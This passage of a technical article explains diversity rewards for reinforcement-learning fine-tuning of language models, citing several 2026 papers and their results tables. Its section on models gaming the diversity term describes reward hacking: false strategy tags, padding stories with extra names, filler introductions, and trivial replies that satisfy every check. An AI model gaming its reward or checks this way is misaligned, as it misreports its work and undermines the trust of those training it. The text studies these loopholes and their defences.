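The bonus helped more on tasks with more solutions and lowered results on the two tasks with the fewest. An entropy penalty had the opposite pattern, improving results on math and lowering them on Countdown. The bonus even lowered pass@8, although varied attempts should matter more with eight tries than with one.

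Four tasks are a small sample, and they differ in more than their number of solutions. If the bonus's effect were unrelated to that number, the four effects would still fall in this order by chance one time in 24. The two versions of Countdown are the fairest comparison because the task is nearly the same, but the difference between them is only 2.4 points.

For a single problem, pass@8 depends only on the total probability of a correct response. A model that is right half the time has the same pass@8 whether its correct responses use one solution or fifteen. Having many solutions probably helps because a random departure from the model's most likely solution is then more likely to reach another correct one, so variety reduces accuracy less.

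Variety can also help across problems. A model that always solves one problem and never solves another averages 50% on both pass@1 and pass@8. A model that solves each problem half the time has the same pass@1 but a pass@8 of 99.6%. An entropy bonus can raise pass@8 by keeping the success rate on the second problem above zero, as long as accuracy on the first doesn't fall too much.

In their training program, Gai and colleagues add the differential term after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, so the division doesn't magnify it when a group is tied. A correct response with probability π gets an extra −γ_p log π and a wrong one gets γ_n log π, with γ_p = 0.03 and γ_n = 0.01 on Countdown. Since log π is negative, every correct response gets a positive addition, and the rarest get the largest. Unlike the 0.01 deduction, the extra term therefore makes rare solutions in an all-correct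 group more likely without pushing the common ones down. The term isn't necessarily small, because a long correct response can easily have a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, which would add 1.5 to its advantage.

On Countdown, differential smoothing improved on GRPO by about 4% at every number of attempts tested. On five math benchmarks, pass@1 rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points, depending on the model and benchmark. The method did better than a general entropy bonus or penalty on Countdown and MATH-500. Using only the term for correct responses or only the term for wrong ones gave smaller gains than using both.

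Differential smoothing also did better for every k on both tasks than the rank factor that He and colleagues use, which changes only the rewards of correct responses. A method that trains directly for pass@k slightly raised pass@64 on math but lowered pass@1, and its training collapsed on Countdown.

Another experiment measured how far each trained model was ahead of its starting model, in percentage points, as the number of attempts increased to 8,192:

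| Attempts | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 16 | +7.5 | +7.4 |
| 128 | +10.3 | +9.8 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 4,096 | −2.6 | +1.9 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

In this experiment, differential smoothing was clearly better than GRPO with a single attempt and with 1,024 or more, but GRPO was level or slightly ahead between 16 and 128. With 4,096 attempts, the model trained with GRPO solved fewer problems than it had before training, which means that some correct solutions had become too rare to find. The model trained with differential smoothing kept enough of them to solve more problems than the starting model.

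## When the model games the diversity term

A bonus for variety can give the model a new shortcut, because a program has to measure how different an answer is, perhaps by a label, a count of names or a distance between embeddings. The model can often raise that measure without giving a meaningfully different answer. Designers therefore need to protect the diversity term from gaming too.

### Declaring one strategy and using another

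In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve optimization problems, such as finding the shortest route. The model can write the problem as equations for Gurobi, a commercial solver. It can also write its own exact algorithm, or a heuristic search, which looks for a good solution without guaranteeing the best one. Each response names one of these three strategies in a tag on its first line, then gives its reasoning and a Python program.

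The trained model wrote three programs to plan a tour of five museum exhibits, and each found the shortest route, 310.6 meters. One used Gurobi, one tried all 24 possible orders, and one started from a random order and repeatedly reversed parts of it.

Without the diversity bonus, a response can earn 5 points: 1 for format, 1 for a program that runs, and 3 for an answer within a millionth of the optimum. The bonus adds up to 0.7 points for a rare strategy and 0.3 for an unusual running time. The strategy part is

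0.7 × (−log p / log N),

where N is the number of successful responses to the problem and p is the share of them with the same strategy.

Suppose all 16 responses in a group solve the problem with Gurobi and have the correct tag. Then p is 1 and the strategy bonus is zero for all of them. If one response has the tag for heuristic search instead, its p is 1/16 and it gets the full 0.7, while the others get about 0.02. The false tag brings no penalty, because the program still works. If all other rewards are equal, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the mislabeled response an advantage of +3.9 and the others −0.26, so training would strongly reinforce the false tag.

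To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues compare the tag with the rest of the response:

- A Gurobi tag requires at least one solver call in the code.
- A heuristic tag requires at least one sign of a heuristic, such as the words "simulated annealing", and no solver calls.
- An exact-algorithm tag requires signs of an exact method, such as dynamic programming, and no solver calls. Signs of heuristics must not outnumber those of exact methods.

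A response that fails the check gets no diversity bonus, and the program leaves it out when it counts strategies. In the example, all 16 bonuses return to zero. The mislabeled response keeps its other points and gets no further penalty.

The check looks for Gurobi solver calls only in the code, but for the other two strategies it also counts words in the explanation as evidence. A response whose code tries all 24 orders of the museum tour might pass as a heuristic search if its explanation discusses simulated annealing at length.

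The program also leaves failed responses out of the counts. Suppose eight responses succeed with Gurobi, one succeeds with a heuristic, and seven fail with a heuristic. The heuristic is rare among the nine successes, so the successful heuristic response earns a bonus of 0.7 and each Gurobi response earns 0.04. If the program counted all 16 responses, the two strategies would be equally common and each success would earn 0.18. The seven failures would raise the bonus for using Gurobi without adding a new way to solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues noted the same side effect in rewards that multiply accuracy by diversity.

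The table shows average results on four test sets for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in percent.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 48.7 |
| No diversity bonus | 42.6 | 58.5 |
| Strategy bonus only | 44.0 | 61.5 |
| Running-time bonus only | 44.4 | 59.0 |
| Both bonuses | 45.6 | 62.3 |

The evidence is stronger for pass@8 than for pass@1. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weights of the two bonuses, pass@8 stayed between 60.9 and 62.3 whenever the strategy bonus had any weight. Pass@1 moved between 43.0 and 45.6 without a clear pattern, so part of its 3-point gain may be due to chance.

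The paper does not report a run without the tag check, or how often responses failed it. Over seven test sets, the model that could choose among three strategies reached 73.5% at pass@8, compared with 69.9% for a model trained to use only Gurobi. This gain is indirect evidence that much of the variety was real, because eight programs that all use Gurobi under different tags would tend to fail on the same problems.

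A model could game the running-time bonus by adding delays. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by rerunning the correct programs from the trained and untrained models, and the trained model had evidently not learned to add delays. On a set of 220 industrial problems, the slowest tenth of programs took at least 150 seconds for the untrained model and at least 85 seconds for the trained one. Median times rose after training on all seven test sets but stayed below a tenth of a second on six.

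But an unusual running time doesn't necessarily mean a different method. Running times can fall into separate groups if they differ by about 28% (assuming natural logarithms). For a program that takes 20 milliseconds, that is less than 6 milliseconds, which loading an extra library could easily add.

### Paying for difference only above a quality threshold

Open-ended answers have no strategy tag to check, so designers often measure the distance between their embeddings. A model can then get a high score by writing nonsense, which is unlike any sensible answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) addresses this with a quality gate, which gives the diversity bonus only to responses that are good enough.

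The method trains one model to answer each prompt in six roles. The roles have only numbers, as in "You are role 1", and the model learns how to make them differ. Leaving out the penalties, the reward is

quality + 100 × gate × d,

where d is half of 1 minus the cosine similarity between a response and the most similar of the other five. The gate is 1 if a reward model, which scores how good a response is, rates it at or above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

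The threshold depends on the prompt. Before training, the original model writes five responses, and the program calculates

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score).

If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. A response can therefore be worse than the original model's average and still get the bonus. Once it passes the threshold, making it more different always increases the reward. Reducing its highest similarity from 0.8 to 0.7 adds 5 points, while the quality reward levels off well above the threshold.

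*Forty Shades of Blue* compares the gate with simpler rewards for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy is the average score, in percent, on seven tests of mathematics, knowledge and other abilities. Distance is 1 minus the average similarity between responses to the same open-ended prompt.

| Reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.9 | 56.6 | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
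| Diversity only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Quality + 1 × diversity | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × diversity | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| Quality + 100 × diversity | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
| Quality gate | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

With a weight of 10 or 100 and no gate, the responses were almost unrelated to each other, and accuracy with roles fell to about 5%. Random guessing would do better, since most of the tests are multiple-choice or yes/no. The gated model avoided this collapse with a weight of 100.

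The gate's advantage over a sum with a weight of 1 is much smaller, and part of it may come from longer training. The 73.2% accuracy matches that of the main model, which trained for four passes through the data, while the comparison models trained for two. The gate's main benefit is that the designer doesn't have to find a safe weight.

A response can also pass the gate and gain distance through superficial changes. An embedding model may place "azul marino" far from "navy blue", although both name the same color. The reward therefore deducts points for answering in the wrong language, exceeding 512 tokens, and making format errors such as mentioning the role number. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that quality sometimes dropped without the language penalty because the model mixed languages, but gives no figures.

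The length penalty did not stop another kind of padding. After training, the model GLM-4-9B began its answers with unnecessary introductions such as "As a model". The reward model tended to score long responses higher, and a short answer with an introduction is still far below 512 tokens. On NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers, GLM-4-9B's quality score fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Removing the introductions raised it to 3.3, so they accounted for about 40% of the loss.

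The gate can also let weak answers through. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original Qwen3-8B named "To Kill a Mockingbird" in all six samples. The trained model gave six different titles, including "The Great Gatsby" but also "The Night Fire", a crime novel that hardly fits the request. The results were better when almost any answer would do. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training.

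### Limiting the credit for extra names

A long list of characters is not an error in a short story, so a quality gate may not catch it. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) ran into this problem in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, when they trained models to write ten stories for each prompt. Their diversity reward averages four parts, for genre, style, tone and the names in the story. A story gets this reward only if it passes at least two of three checks, which test whether it follows the prompt, is complete, and contains no comments from outside the story.

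The reward for names is

(1 − average overlap)⁵,

where a name's overlap is the share of the other nine stories that also use it. Suppose a story has four names, two that appear in all ten stories and two that appear in no other. The average overlap is 0.5, so the reward is only 0.03. If the model adds 12 new names, the average overlap falls to 2/16 and the reward rises to 0.51, although the two overused names are still there.

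Solati Dehkordi and Lampos therefore cap the denominator at the number of names the original model typically uses. With a cap of four, the overlap in the example stays at 2/4 no matter how many new names the model adds.

They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B with four versions of the reward. The table shows the average number of different names in a group of ten stories and how many of those names appeared in more than one story.

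| Reward for names | Different names | Repeated names |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28 | 4.7 |
| No cap | 62 | 2.8 |
| Cap | 26 | 1.5 |
| Penalty for an unusual number of names | 49 | 2.4 |
| Total overlap instead of average | 21 | 2.1 |

Without the cap, the number of names more than doubled. A separate penalty for having too many or too few names reduced this growth but did not stop it. Using the total overlap made the number of names fall, probably because leaving out a name can then never lower the reward. The cap kept the number of names close to the original and reduced repetition the most.

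The genre reward had another loophole. There are nine genre categories, so the most even division of ten stories has one genre twice and the other eight once. The simplest version gives a story full marks if its genre appears once or twice in the group, so ten stories could earn full marks with only five genres, each used twice. The final version deducts points when too many genres appear twice, which lowers each story's genre reward in the five-genre case from 1 to 0.56. The researchers applied the same rule to style and tone. The combined score for all three rose from 1.71 to 1.92 out of 3.

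None of the four parts measures the plot, so a model could change the characters' names, the setting and the tone while telling much the same story. Human judges still saw more variety. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated sets of five stories 3.87 for diversity on average, compared with 2.95 and 2.82 for two other training methods. Their quality ratings were 4.02, 1.79 and 4.01 respectively.

Embedding distance can be a misleading measure of diversity. The method that judges rated 2.95 for diversity had the greatest average distance between stories, but it completed fewer than 2% of them. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used embedding distance as the diversity reward, the distance was barely greater than with their own method (0.230 against 0.226), but the stories varied much less in style and tone.

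### Aiming for a fixed amount of variety

A cap limits how much reward a model can get from adding more of something, while exceeding a target lowers the reward. In *Generative design of intrinsically disordered protein regions with IDiom*, Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) used targets to train IDiom, a language model that specializes in writing sequences for disordered regions, the parts of proteins that don't fold into a stable shape. They wanted sequences that would gather in a chosen part of the cell, and they used another model, ProtGPS, to predict whether a sequence would do so.

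A model might get a high predicted score for the chosen location by repeating a few amino acids that ProtGPS associates with it. The reward therefore includes a penalty proportional to (H − 2.7)², where H is the sequence's entropy in nats (natural-log units). H appears to describe the mix of amino acids within a sequence.

A sequence that repeats one amino acid has an entropy of zero, so its squared distance from the target of 2.7 is 7.29. An equal mix of 15 amino acids has an entropy of 2.71 and incurs almost no penalty. An equal mix of all 20 has the maximum entropy of 3.00 and a squared distance of 0.09. A reward that kept rising with entropy would favor this last mix, although natural disordered regions contain some amino acids much more than others.

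Liu and colleagues also set a target length of 100 amino acids and a target ProtGPS score of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model therefore earns no extra reward for pushing the prediction above 0.9 or making sequences ever longer.

If the entropy term measures only the mix of amino acids within a sequence, it ignores their order. A sequence made of 15 long blocks, each repeating one amino acid, would score as well as a thoroughly mixed one. A model could also write the same sequence every time without a penalty from this term. The KL penalty protects against that repetition, because the starting model would normally give any one sequence of 100 amino acids a tiny probability. The KL divergence stayed below 0.4 throughout training, which makes a collapse to one sequence very unlikely.

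A single entropy target can also be wrong for some tasks. Liu and colleagues used 2.7 nats for every location, but the sequences for two of the four locations they analyzed were rich in glycine. If the best sequences for a location have an entropy of 2.3 nats, the penalty pushes the model away from them, much as a penalty for identical entries discourages a correct answer of "no" in every field. Liu and colleagues don't describe a run without the entropy term, so its effect on the sequences is unknown.

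### Taking the lowest of several scores

A quality gate prevents diversity from making up for poor quality, but a good response can still earn its quality reward without being different. Taking the minimum of the two scores would require both. In *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), Kuaishou GameMind Lab applies this idea to models that play game characters. After supervised training, the models sometimes wrote overly long replies, made formatting errors, or copied their own earlier lines. The reward for the next stage is

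min(format, length, diversity),

where each score is either 0 or 1:

- Format is 1 if the reply follows all the formatting rules, including those for marking actions.
- Length is 1 if the reply has between 1 and 100 characters, not counting descriptions of actions.
- Diversity is 0 if any sentence is too similar to one in the character's earlier replies, and 1 otherwise.

The program compares two sentences by listing the pairs of neighboring characters in each. It divides the number of pairs they share by the number of distinct pairs in the two combined, and the limit for this ratio is 0.4. The reward is the minimum of the three scores, so a copy of an earlier reply earns nothing, even if it is short and well formatted. If the scores were added instead, the copy would earn 2 points out of 3.

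The drawback is that a reply with one fault scores the same as a reply with three, so GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every reply has a fault. The lab chose reinforcement learning partly because the faults appeared only some of the time, so many groups should contain some replies that earn the reward.

The diversity score also becomes stricter as a conversation continues, because each new sentence has more earlier ones it could match. A reply that repeats a character's catchphrase scores zero, even if the phrase suits the role.

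The minimum can't protect against a trivial answer that satisfies all three scores. The program ignores sentences with fewer than five characters, and a reply made up only of such sentences automatically gets full marks for diversity. A model could therefore answer "Yes." to everything and earn the maximum reward, if that reply meets the formatting rules. It might also avoid the length limit by moving text into descriptions of actions.

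None of the three scores measures whether a reply is correct, fits the character or answers the player. According to *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, general abilities such as using software tools declined over the supervised and reinforcement learning stages. The lab attributes this to training data concentrated on one fictional world. To recover those abilities, the lab trained the original model to imitate the role-playing model.
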